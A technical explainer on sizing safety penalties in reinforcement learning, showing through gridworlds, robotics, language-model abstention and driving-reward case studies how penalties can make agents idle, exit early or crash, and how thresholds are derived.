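A standard textbook example shows what happens when an agent is penalized as much for idling as for working. *Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes a grid four squares wide and three high, with one blocked square. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. The top-right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Every other square gives the same reward per step, so bumping into a wall earns the same reward as making progress.

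| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits and never finish |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Head for +1 and take no risk at all of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round, with a small risk near the −1 exit |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk |
| Below −1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |

(Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges.)

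The +1 exit is five moves from the start and the −1 exit is four. Without slips, a reward of $r$ per step gives returns of $5r+1$ and $4r-1$, so the −1 exit is better when $r$ is below −2, because the step saved then outweighs the 2 points lost at the exit. Slips make the route to the +1 exit longer and riskier, so the agent abandons it at a milder penalty.

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the best move in every square for the harshest range of penalties. From the start, the agent walks along the bottom row and up into the −1 exit. In Gao's solution, the agent still heads for +1 from the square just left of the −1 exit, while in the textbook's it takes the nearest exit. Solving the equations for that square shows that the agent switches to the −1 exit at a penalty of about −1.65, slightly below the textbook's threshold. Under any harsher penalty, about nine in ten trips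 from the start end at −1.

Robot training can produce the same behaviour. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm has to reach a target without touching the pillars in between. The reward subtracts the distance to the target and a fixed penalty at every step, plus 0.2 by default for a collision. In early runs, collisions ended the episode, and the policy trained without the paper's obstacle-avoidance term ended up colliding every time. The researchers attributed this to a failure to learn, but crashing early may also have earned a higher total reward, because it stopped the per-step penalties. They then let episodes continue after a collision.

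Ending an episode sets all later rewards to zero, which helps the agent if those rewards would have been negative and hurts it if they would have been positive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes the second case, in which a human expert could end the episode by stopping the robot. The policy learned to put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the researchers set no penalty for interventions, because losing the rest of the episode already acted as one. They fixed this by having the training algorithm count the value of the state that would have come next, even though the episode still ended.

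Language-model training can also produce early exits. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an image generator that inspects its own picture, edits it if necessary and signals when it is done. Originally, stopping on a wrong image incurred a penalty of 0.5 and stopping on a correct one earned no bonus. A variant added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one that was already correct. With these changes, stopping broke even at 50% confidence that the image was correct, down from 100%. Accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and in 112 of the 116 remaining failures, the model had stopped on an image that was still wrong.

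### Putting the work off

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot to reach a target between 1 and 5 metres away. Each episode lasted 6 seconds, and the robot could earn the task reward only by being near the target in the last second. Throughout the episode, it received penalties for joint torques, sudden movements, collisions and hard footfalls. These penalties were larger when it walked. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

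Discounting explains why. Suppose the robot waits for $k$ steps and then walks for $m$ steps at a cost of $c$ each, while the reward $R$ arrives at step $T$ whatever it does. The penalised return is

$$\gamma^T R-\lambda c\,\gamma^k\,\frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma}.$$

With discounting, an agent can shrink its penalties by waiting, without reducing a reward paid at the end of the episode. For example, an agent might have 100 steps to complete a 40-step walk, with a reward R = 10 paid at step 100, a penalty c = 1 for each step walked, a penalty weight λ = 0.1 and a discount factor γ = 0.99. Setting off at once gives a return of 0.35, and waiting for 60 steps first gives 1.85. Without discounting, both would give 6.

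If the robot received the reward on arrival, waiting $k$ steps would multiply the whole return by $\gamma^k$. The best choice would then be to set off at once if the trip was worth making, and never to set off otherwise. But Rudin and colleagues gave the reward at the end of the episode because a robot that gets more reward for arriving sooner tends to rush. When they rewarded closeness to the target throughout the episode, the resulting policy moved so aggressively that they didn't try it on the real robot.

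The researchers kept the late reward and added a penalty of 1, before weighting, for every step in which the robot moved slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target. This offsets the advantage of waiting without requiring the robot to hurry. They would have preferred to count energy use without discounting, but their training algorithm needed a discount factor below 1 to remain stable.

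### A faulty objective or failed learning

An inactive agent may have found the best policy under its objective, or it may have failed to find a better one. In the gridworlds with λ above 1, the objective causes the inaction because every policy that reaches the goal has a negative return. Better training would only make the agent more reliably inactive. In other cases, inaction is a local optimum. Any small change to the policy lowers the return, but a large change could lead to a policy with a much higher return.

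An agent that usually fails early in training can learn to do nothing. Consider an undiscounted 100-step task with a reward of 10 for success and a safety penalty of 1 per step, weighted by λ = 0.05. An agent that always succeeds has a return of 5, while one that succeeds one time in ten has a return of −4. Attempting the task is better than doing nothing only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. Training therefore pushes the weaker agent towards inactivity, and it then no longer gets the practice it needs to improve. If λ starts at 0.001, attempts are worthwhile once the success rate passes 1%, so increasing λ gradually can help.

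To tell the two causes apart, a designer can compare the penalised return of doing nothing with that of a policy known to do the task well, such as a hand-written controller, a human demonstration, a planner's solution or an agent trained with a lower penalty weight. If the good policy scores higher but the trained agent still does nothing, learning has failed. If doing nothing scores higher, the problem is probably the objective.

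The comparison needs some care:

- Both scores should use the weight and discount factor from training. Undiscounted totals would have shown no advantage to the late start in the 40-step walk.
- A low score for one good policy doesn't prove that inaction is optimal. In the station concourse at λ = 1, driving straight through the crowd has a return of −2.6, but the wall route has a return of 4.5.
- The good policy should use only information and actions that the agent has. Otherwise its score may be out of reach for any policy the agent could learn.

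In SafeLife, whether inaction is optimal seems to depend on the level. In a static level, an agent that removes a few red cells without touching anything else earns a positive return at any penalty weight λ, so complete inaction can't be optimal where such cells exist. Wainwright and Eckersley note that agents complete some of the easier levels safely even without a penalty. In the random levels, an agent that moves on to a new level incurs penalties for changes it didn't cause, so staying put may be the best policy.

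*Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) studies early exit by comparing trained agents with a reference policy. The agent plans a bricklayer's career from age 16 to 65, choosing each year how to divide its time among seven activities and how hard to work. The career ends early if the main activity takes up less than 15% of the time over five years. The reference policy came from dynamic programming, which calculates a good plan by working backwards from the last year, and it completed the full career. Agents trained by trial and error lasted until age 27.8 on average. The gap suggests that learning failed, although the agents were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't observe the five-year record that decided when the career ended.

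The researchers then let training continue past the point where the career would have ended, with a penalty of 1 for each year below the 15% threshold. When tested under the original rule, these agents left even earlier, at an average age of 24.7, and half left at 21, the earliest possible age. This time Maass and Janzen blame the penalised objective, arguing that the optimal plan under it spends no time on the main activity. Scoring the full-career plan under the same penalised reward would test this claim directly.

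With the division of time fixed to match the reference plan and the agents learning only how hard to work, all ten training runs reached 65. But within the first 1% of training, eight of them settled on maximum effort at the start of the career, which wore out the simulated knee. The other two found gentler policies, one of them close to the reference, so the agents were able to learn a better policy.

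A model that can decline to answer may get stuck in a similar way. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) simulates a model that answers half its questions with 90% accuracy and the other half with 20%, for an average of 55%. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and abstaining scores 0, answering breaks even at an accuracy of λ/(1+λ). The paper predicts a collapse into abstention when average accuracy is below this level, which happens here once λ exceeds about 1.2. At λ = 2, answering everything has an average return of −0.35, but answering only the easier half would return +0.35 if the model could tell the two halves apart. Once the model abstains from everything, every reward is zero, and it loses the training signal from which it could have learned to be selective.

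In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call the equivalent failure in language-model agents the inaction trap. When they trained agents on a penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run. That objective is faulty because it doesn't reward acting. But they warn that the trap can also appear when the objective includes a task reward. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Early in training, all the attempts at a hard task may fail, so the task reward can't distinguish between them, and the penalty favours whichever attempt did least.

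Their remedies include a few scripted demonstrations of good behaviour and a small reward for actions that follow the rules. Rudin and colleagues similarly gave their robot a bonus for moving towards the target until it was earning half the maximum task reward. Such temporary help can get an agent out of a local optimum, but if the objective itself favours inaction, the agent will probably drift back to it once the help ends.

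## How large a fixed penalty should be

A designer has to choose the size of a fixed penalty before training. A failure penalty has a minimum size but, in theory, no maximum, because a safe policy never incurs it. A running penalty also has a maximum, because even the policy the designer wants incurs it. With either kind, a penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged can still stop the agent from learning that policy.

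### A lower bound for failure penalties

A failure penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain on the way to failing. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient size for environments without randomness, where the task reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Some states are failures, and others lead to failure whatever the agent does next, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. Thomas and colleagues assume that failure follows within $H$ steps of reaching such a state, which for the car is at most its braking time. After a failure, the agent loses $C$ at every step forever.

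An action that makes failure unavoidable earns the agent at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, followed by endless penalties. Its return is therefore at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})-C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least $r_{\min}$ per step, for a return of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is always better if the first return is smaller than the second, which means

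$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, $C$ must exceed 0.11 for $H$ = 10 and 1.73 for $H$ = 100. These numbers are small because the agent receives the penalty $C$ again at every step after failing. A single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$ has the same effect. The table gives the minimum single penalty for this reward range.

| Steps until failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
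|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 | 105 |
| 400 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5,470 | 492 |

For an agent with γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away is discounted to less than 0.003% of its size, so it has to be very large to affect the agent's choices. The bound covers the worst case, in which the doomed agent earns the highest reward and the safe one earns the lowest, and many tasks need a smaller penalty.

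The bound also depends on whether the rewards are positive or negative. With rewards from −1 to 0, the single penalty for 10 steps at γ = 0.99 rises from 11 to 111, because failing can save the agent from losing 1 at every later step. For the same reason, adding a running penalty may require a larger failure penalty. If the running penalty subtracts up to 0.5 per step from rewards of 0 to 1, $C$ has to exceed 0.66 instead of 0.11.

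### The threshold theorem

Similar reasoning explains the theorem by Massiani and colleagues that a finite failure penalty is enough and a larger one does no harm. Their agent receives a single penalty $p$ when it fails, and $T_f$ is the longest that failure can take once it has become unavoidable. Once failure is unavoidable, the penalty lowers the return by at least $p\gamma^{T_f}$, which grows without limit as $p$ grows. A safe policy's return doesn't depend on $p$. Above some finite $p$, giving up safety is therefore always worse than keeping it.

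For discrete time steps, their sufficient penalty is any $p$ above

$$p^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\bar r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\Delta}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $\bar r$ is the highest reward available once failure is unavoidable, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. Δ is the highest reward for an action that leads to or remains in a doomed state, minus the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent safe. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and the worst case for every term, the threshold is 12.7 for $T_f$ = 10 and 177 for $T_f$ = 100. Thomas and colleagues' bound gives similar values of 11 and 173.

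In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point of reward per second until it reaches the far end, which takes up to 5 seconds. If it drives off the near edge instead, it earns 1 point per second while it falls, then hits the floor and breaks. With a discount that shrinks rewards by 63% per second, the formula gives a penalty threshold of 4.4 for a one-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall.

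Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. In the shelf example, ending the episode with a penalty at the edge of the shelf lowers the threshold from 4.4 to 1.0. They also show that a more patient agent can need a larger penalty. When the agent loses reward every second it stays safe, a patient agent gives more weight to the future losses it could escape by failing. In the same example, the threshold falls from 27 to 4.3 as the discounting timescale rises from a quarter of a second to two seconds, then rises to 5.4 at ten seconds.

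The choice of task reward can matter even more. In a simulation of a satellite that has to hold a stable orbit, a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere worked with any positive failure penalty. Rewarding the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed, including speeds at which it was bound to crash or drift out of range, raised the penalty threshold to 111. Penalising high speeds and thruster use instead raised it to 136, because some safe states had lower values than states from which failure was unavoidable.

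### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem describes the best possible policy under several assumptions:

- **No randomness.** Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to random disturbances if the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbances are. If it can't, they expect failure penalties to harm the task.
- **A limit on the time to failure.** Smooth models of physical systems often break this assumption, because a state just past the point of no return can take arbitrarily long to fail.
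- **Zero accepted risk.** With a non-zero risk budget, even the ideal penalty can leave unsafe policies tied with the right one.
- **Exact values.** A neural network uses the same parameters for safe and doomed states, so a change in the penalty can alter its estimates for both. Whether a finite penalty is then enough is an open question.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments. In their version, a safe action leads to failure with a probability below ε if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. An unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps with a probability of at least $q$. For rewards from 0 to 1, the main condition is

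$$C>\frac{1-q\gamma^{H}}{q\gamma^{H}-\varepsilon},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. With $q$ = 0.9, $H$ = 10 and γ = 0.99, the minimum is 0.24 for ε = 0.05, 0.59 for ε = 0.5 and 13 for ε = 0.8. Above ε = 0.81, no penalty satisfies the condition. The agent now risks the penalty whichever action it takes, so raising $C$ does less to separate the two. The appendix also remarks that $q$ cannot exceed ε, which would rule out every penalty. That is true only if some action has a risk of about ε, so the bound needs an environment in which every action is either fairly safe or very likely to fail.

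Entropy-regularised learning, a popular family of training algorithms, weakens the guarantee in another way. It adds a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably, which helps the agent explore. The temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty exactly recovers the safe policy in this setting. A large enough penalty can only push the probability of each fatal action below a chosen level δ wherever failure is still avoidable.

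Under these policies, the odds of choosing a fatal action over a safe one are $e^{-g/\alpha}$, where $g$ is the difference between their estimated values. Keeping the odds below δ requires $g$ to be greater than $\alpha\ln(1/\delta)$. For δ = 0.001, this threshold is 0.69 at a temperature of 0.1 and 6.9 at a temperature of 1, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature. Even this δ may be too high for long episodes. If an agent spent 1,000 steps in states with one fatal action available, it would have a 63% chance of taking it.

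The guarantee is stronger if the designer switches off the policy's randomness after training, so that it always takes its most probable action. Massiani and colleagues prove that this version is safe above a finite penalty. In their experiments, higher temperatures also made it more resistant to disturbances but worse at the task. A simulated one-legged robot with a failure penalty of 500 hopped more slowly, and in some runs it stood still and collected the reward for staying upright.

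### The upper limit on running penalties

The delivery robot in the station concourse shows why the theorem doesn't apply to running penalties. The wall route is best when the weight λ is between about 0.17 and 3.0. Below that range the robot drives through the crowd, and above it the robot stays in the depot.

In theory, a designer who is unsure how large to make a failure penalty can err on the high side, but setting a running penalty either too high or too low is risky. For the concourse, a reasonable weight is about 0.7, roughly four times the lower limit and a quarter of the upper one. The upper limit is the break-even weight, which falls as the task gets longer.

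### Why large penalties can prevent learning

An agent that often fails early in training can give up on a task, and a large failure penalty makes this more likely even if a perfect policy would never pay it. Suppose a task pays 10 for success, an attempt fails with probability $f$, and a failure has a penalty of $p$. Ignoring discounting, an attempt is better than doing nothing only if

$$10(1-f)>pf,\qquad\text{or}\qquad f<\frac{10}{10+p}.$$

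With a penalty of 100, attempts are worthwhile if fewer than about 9% of them fail. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit is about 1%. An agent that fails 5% of the time would keep practising under the smaller penalty but could learn to do nothing under the larger one, even though the best policy is the same under both.

Thomas and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they trained simulated robots to run without falling over or hitting their heads. The agents practised partly in a learned model of the environment, where they could experience failures without causing them in the environment itself. The algorithm normally recalculated $C$ from the rewards it had seen. When the researchers instead fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures during training, but the agents learned the task more slowly.

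Large penalties can also cause numerical problems. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the value of a safe state is at most 100, whereas the table above includes a failure penalty of 5,470. A 2% error in estimating that penalty is about 109, more than the whole range of safe values. Training usually minimises the squared error, so a few failures can dominate an update and obscure the differences between good and mediocre safe actions. A neural network also tends to smooth out the sudden drop in value where failure becomes unavoidable, which makes nearby safe states look worse than they are.

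Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though their theorem allows any larger one. But their formula depends on quantities that a designer seldom knows, such as the longest time to failure and the value of the worst safe state.

### Estimating the penalty from learned values

An agent can estimate a suitable failure penalty for itself. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, without discounting. They propose an unsafe-state reward just below

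$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{K}\right\}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. $D$ is the longest average time to end the task, across all starting points and all policies that are sure to end it eventually. $K$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 when the environment has no randomness and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance, so a more random environment needs a larger penalty.

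A smaller penalty can also be enough for some task rewards, contrary to the paper's claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe for every task reward. Suppose an agent can step either to a goal worth 1 or into lava, and rewards range from 0 to 1. Here $D$ and $K$ are both 1, so the formula gives a lava reward of −1, but the agent would also choose the goal if the lava reward were −0.5 or 0. The formula is better understood as a guarantee that holds even when the task reward is unknown.

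Since $D$ and $K$ are hard to measure, the algorithm sets the penalty to the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated for any state. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, emphasises that this adds no new settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The researchers tested the method in a gridworld with a goal worth 1, a loss of 0.1 per step and a square of lava. A random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. For comparison, they tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty gave a good balance. The learned penalty grew when the researchers made the environment more random.

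They then used a version of Safety Gym, the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, in which hitting a hazard ended the episode. The agent with the learned penalty crashed far less often than an agent trained with the default penalty of 1 and two agents trained with a cost budget of zero, but it earned a lower return. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the lower return to the reward for moving towards the goal, which favours direct routes, and they acknowledge that the method produces very cautious policies.

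The learned penalty may also keep growing. Just before an unavoidable crash, a state's value is about equal to the penalty. Once the agent learns this value, that value becomes the lowest on record, and subtracting the highest value from it gives a still larger penalty. By the threshold theorem, this growth need not change the best policy, but it could make learning slower and less stable. The method also treats all failures as equally bad. It applies only to failures that end the episode, so it can't set the weight on a running penalty.

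### Low and high penalties compared

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compare an agent trained with a low safety penalty to one trained with a high penalty on two tasks. They trained each agent ten times with soft actor-critic, a common entropy-regularised algorithm, and tested every trained policy on 1,000 episodes.

On both tasks, following the reference path exactly would break the safety rule. A simulated vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to either side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop that rose half a metre above a 3 m ceiling. The table also includes the paper's own method, which trains a backup policy to return the system to safety and corrects any action that would leave the backup unable to do this.

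| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Sideways error | Safe episodes, quadrotor | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Action correction | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty made both systems much safer. The vehicle's tracking error doubled, while the quadrotor's rose slightly, by less than the uncertainty in the results. A vehicle that stays in its lane cannot avoid some extra error. Its sideways error would be 0.35 m if it followed the path as closely as the lane limits allowed, and 1.77 m if it ignored the path and drove down the middle.

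The high-penalty vehicle was therefore more cautious than it needed to be. The vehicle with action correction never left the lane either, and it was more accurate in position, speed and heading. It would have incurred no safety penalty, so it would have earned a higher return under the high-penalty objective too. The objective doesn't account for the extra caution, then, because it favoured a better policy that training didn't produce. Results also varied widely between training runs with the low penalty, so a designer who tests a penalty on a single run could easily misjudge it.

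### A sweep of running-penalty weights

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) test penalty weights in six games built on the video game Doom, where the agent sees only the screen. In Remedy Rush, for example, it collects health items and incurs a cost for picking up poison. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down into a cave and incurs a cost for injuries from falling. The table shows the task reward and the unweighted cost per episode for agents trained with four weights on the easiest level.

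| Game (reward / cost) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 16.4 / 9.1 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Volcanic Venture | 128.6 / 92.2 | 42.3 / 19.1 | 25.9 / 6.0 | 17.6 / 2.1 |
| Remedy Rush | 94.9 / 50.5 | 57.0 / 23.1 | 18.3 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Collateral Damage | 109.6 / 41.3 | 86.7 / 33.2 | 64.8 / 24.6 | 30.4 / 8.6 |
| Precipice Plunge | 609.7 / 408.4 | 441.6 / 399.1 | 196.9 / 2.3 | 203.5 / 1.2 |
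| Detonator's Dilemma | 35.3 / 13.3 | 27.9 / 10.3 | 18.4 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 0.2 |

No single penalty weight λ suits all six games. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the agent's reward by 41% in Collateral Damage and by more than 99% in Armament Burden. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that reducing accumulated safety penalties requires giving up reward, and that finding a good weight takes slow and expensive trial and error.

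In Precipice Plunge, the sudden change near λ = 1 seems to come from the objective. Without discounting, the reckless agent trained at λ = 0.1 and the careful one trained at λ = 2 would have equal penalised returns if both were scored at a λ of almost exactly 1. Above that value, the careful agent's return would be higher.

The collapse in Remedy Rush looks more like a learning failure. The agent trained at λ = 2 had a penalised return of about −0.1, while the agent trained at λ = 0.5 would have scored about 11 (57.0 − 2 × 23.1) under the same weight. In Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent has to blow up barrels without harming bystanders or itself, the agent trained at λ = 2 scored 0.2, while the one trained at λ = 0.1 would have scored 8.8, again with a weight of 2. These totals leave out the discounting used in training, but rewards and costs in both games come from individual events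 spread over the episode, so discounting is unlikely to reverse such large differences.

HASARD states that an agent can always avoid the costs in its games. If so, a sufficiently skilled agent could earn a positive return at any penalty weight. The agents at λ = 2 stopped collecting items or blowing up barrels before they had learned to do so safely.

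## Testing a penalty weight on known cases: autonomous driving

A sweep like HASARD's needs a training run for every weight, but a designer can catch many bad weights before training by calculating the returns of a few outcomes that people would easily rank. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving rewards. They surveyed 19 papers and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

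### A crash or a parked car

The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would choose the parked car, so it should have the higher return. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, assuming plausible values where a paper left out the route length or speed.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
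|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, after imitating humans | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
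| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(CARLA is a widely used driving simulator. For the crash among pedestrians, the appendix prints −515.71, but its formula gives −2,342, which also matches its later results.)

In seven of the nine, the crash has the higher return. One of the seven is the racing game, which Knox and colleagues agree shouldn't have to meet real-world safety standards.

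In the roundabout reward, the collision penalty is too small relative to the reward for driving. At its best speed of 5 m/s, the car earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second. A collision subtracts 10 points, which the car earns back in about a fifth of a second. By the halfway point it has collected 612.5 points, so the penalty would have to exceed 661.5 for staying parked to score higher than crashing there.

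In the driving case, the task reward accumulates but the penalty applies only once. SafeLife has the opposite imbalance, with penalties accumulating against a limited task reward.

### The break-even success rate

A reward can pass the first test and still tolerate frequent crashes. The second test finds the success probability $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

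$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},\qquad p=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds half a route. The distance per collision is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)\times\text{route length}.$$

Under the intersection reward, for example, the agent loses 0.01 every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers six lane widths, or about 20 metres. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds.

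- A successful crossing takes 20 steps, for a return of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps, for a return of −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- A parked car waits for 100 steps, for a return of −1.

The break-even success rate is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash, which is one collision every 0.11 km. Under this reward, an agent that crashed on one crossing in ten would still earn clearly more by driving than by not driving.

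The pedestrian reward is the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. Even under this reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's collision rate from US police reports, multiplying the risk by 37 to account for drunkenness. The comparison is rough because the human figures cover all kinds of roads, and intersections are more dangerous per metre than empty highways, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

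These calculations leave out discounting because Knox and colleagues regard it as an aid to training, not as part of the task. Discounting has little effect in the intersection example, where the training discount factor of 0.99 per step raises the break-even distance to about 0.14 km. The time limit has a larger effect. For intersections with blocked views, the limit in the same paper is 60 seconds, so a parked car loses 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, this larger penalty for waiting lowers the break-even distance to 0.05 km, so a car can crash more often and still score better than a parked one.

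### Why the penalty has to be so large

Many driving rewards pay for progress, and for these the calculation simplifies. Suppose the car earns $b$ per kilometre and loses $P$ for a collision, while a parked car earns nothing. On a route of length $L$, success returns $bL$ and a crash halfway returns $bL/2-P$. Substituting these into the two formulas gives

$$\text{break-even distance per collision}=\frac{P}{b}.$$

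The route length cancels out. But if $P$ is less than $bL/2$, no valid success rate exists, because a car that is certain to crash halfway still gets a higher return than one that stays parked. With $P$ = 1,000 and $b$ = 1,000, a crash halfway along a 1 km route returns −500, but a crash halfway along a 10 km route returns 4,000. A reward that passes the first test on short training routes can therefore fail it on longer ones.

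The formula also shows how far typical penalties fall short of human standards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in more difficult conditions such as San Francisco. The original CARLA reward gives 1,000 points per kilometre, so matching the San Francisco rate would take a collision penalty of 24.8 million points. The reward's actual penalty for total collision damage is 0.00002, plus 2 points if the car ends up fully in another lane.

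Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would give the weights a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1 and deaths were the only cost, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million km.

### Would the right penalty stop the car from moving?

Requiring 24,800 km per collision at the intersection would raise the penalty from 10 to about 2.2 million. Even an agent that crashed once in a million crossings would then do better to stay put. An untrained car may therefore learn never to drive, as with any large failure penalty.

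Knox and colleagues reply that training could begin with a policy that already drives well, or with a small collision weight that rises to its true value as the driving improves. In the intersection example, attempts are worthwhile at a penalty of 2.7 for an agent that succeeds half the time, and at a penalty of 179 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. Because the low weight would be temporary, the final reward would still express the risk that people accept. They did not test this, and they list learning from a reward that passes their tests as future work.

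Later experiments support the concern about freezing. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that a car acting at random is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, so it may learn not to accelerate. They recommend more exploration, so that the car reaches the goal often enough to learn from it. Another option is to remove a car when it collides but not penalise it, so that it loses only the chance of reaching its goal.

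A car can also learn to stay still without a large collision penalty. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars on an older reward that added up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. When they quadrupled the data in each training update, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the car had stopped driving, because a stationary car still earned good position and orientation rewards. A similar reward worked well in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, because the car starts each episode moving at a human driver's speed, which kept it from settling into inactivity early in training.

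Some cars that wait too long need better training rather than a lower penalty. After 100 billion steps of self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other, the driving policies in *CounterPlay* (2026) still failed to yield properly or ran out of time. Another billion steps of ordinary training hardly helped. Policies whose training went back to the situations before failures scored 7.9 points higher on interactive traffic scenes, with the same reward settings.

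*CORAL* (2026) changes its reward weights in stages during training, as Knox and colleagues suggested, but it also raises the bonus for reaching the goal by 40% of the base amount at each stage. Unless the collision penalty grows as fast, the car's tolerance for crashes will rise instead of falling.

### Reward weights in 2025 and 2026

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error: they trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the weights. This risks fitting the weights to a particular algorithm or length of training. Designers have since tried several other approaches.

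Some papers set the weights by priority. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) gives keeping a safe distance two-thirds of the weight among the three non-terminal terms because the task is safety-critical. But the break-even success rate depends on each term's total over a trip, which such a share alone doesn't determine.

Other reward functions penalise cars for standing still, which can make crashing score better than waiting even when the collision penalty is large. *SceneFactory* (2026) subtracts 6 for a collision and 0.05 for each step below 1 m/s, to discourage the car from stopping and waiting. After 120 such steps, the car has lost as much as it would in a collision. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 500 points for a collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal. But a stationary car loses 5 points every twentieth of a second for missing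 its target speed, which adds up to 500 points in five seconds. The episode ends only after ten seconds of slow driving, so a car that stays still loses 1,000 points, twice the penalty for crashing at the start.

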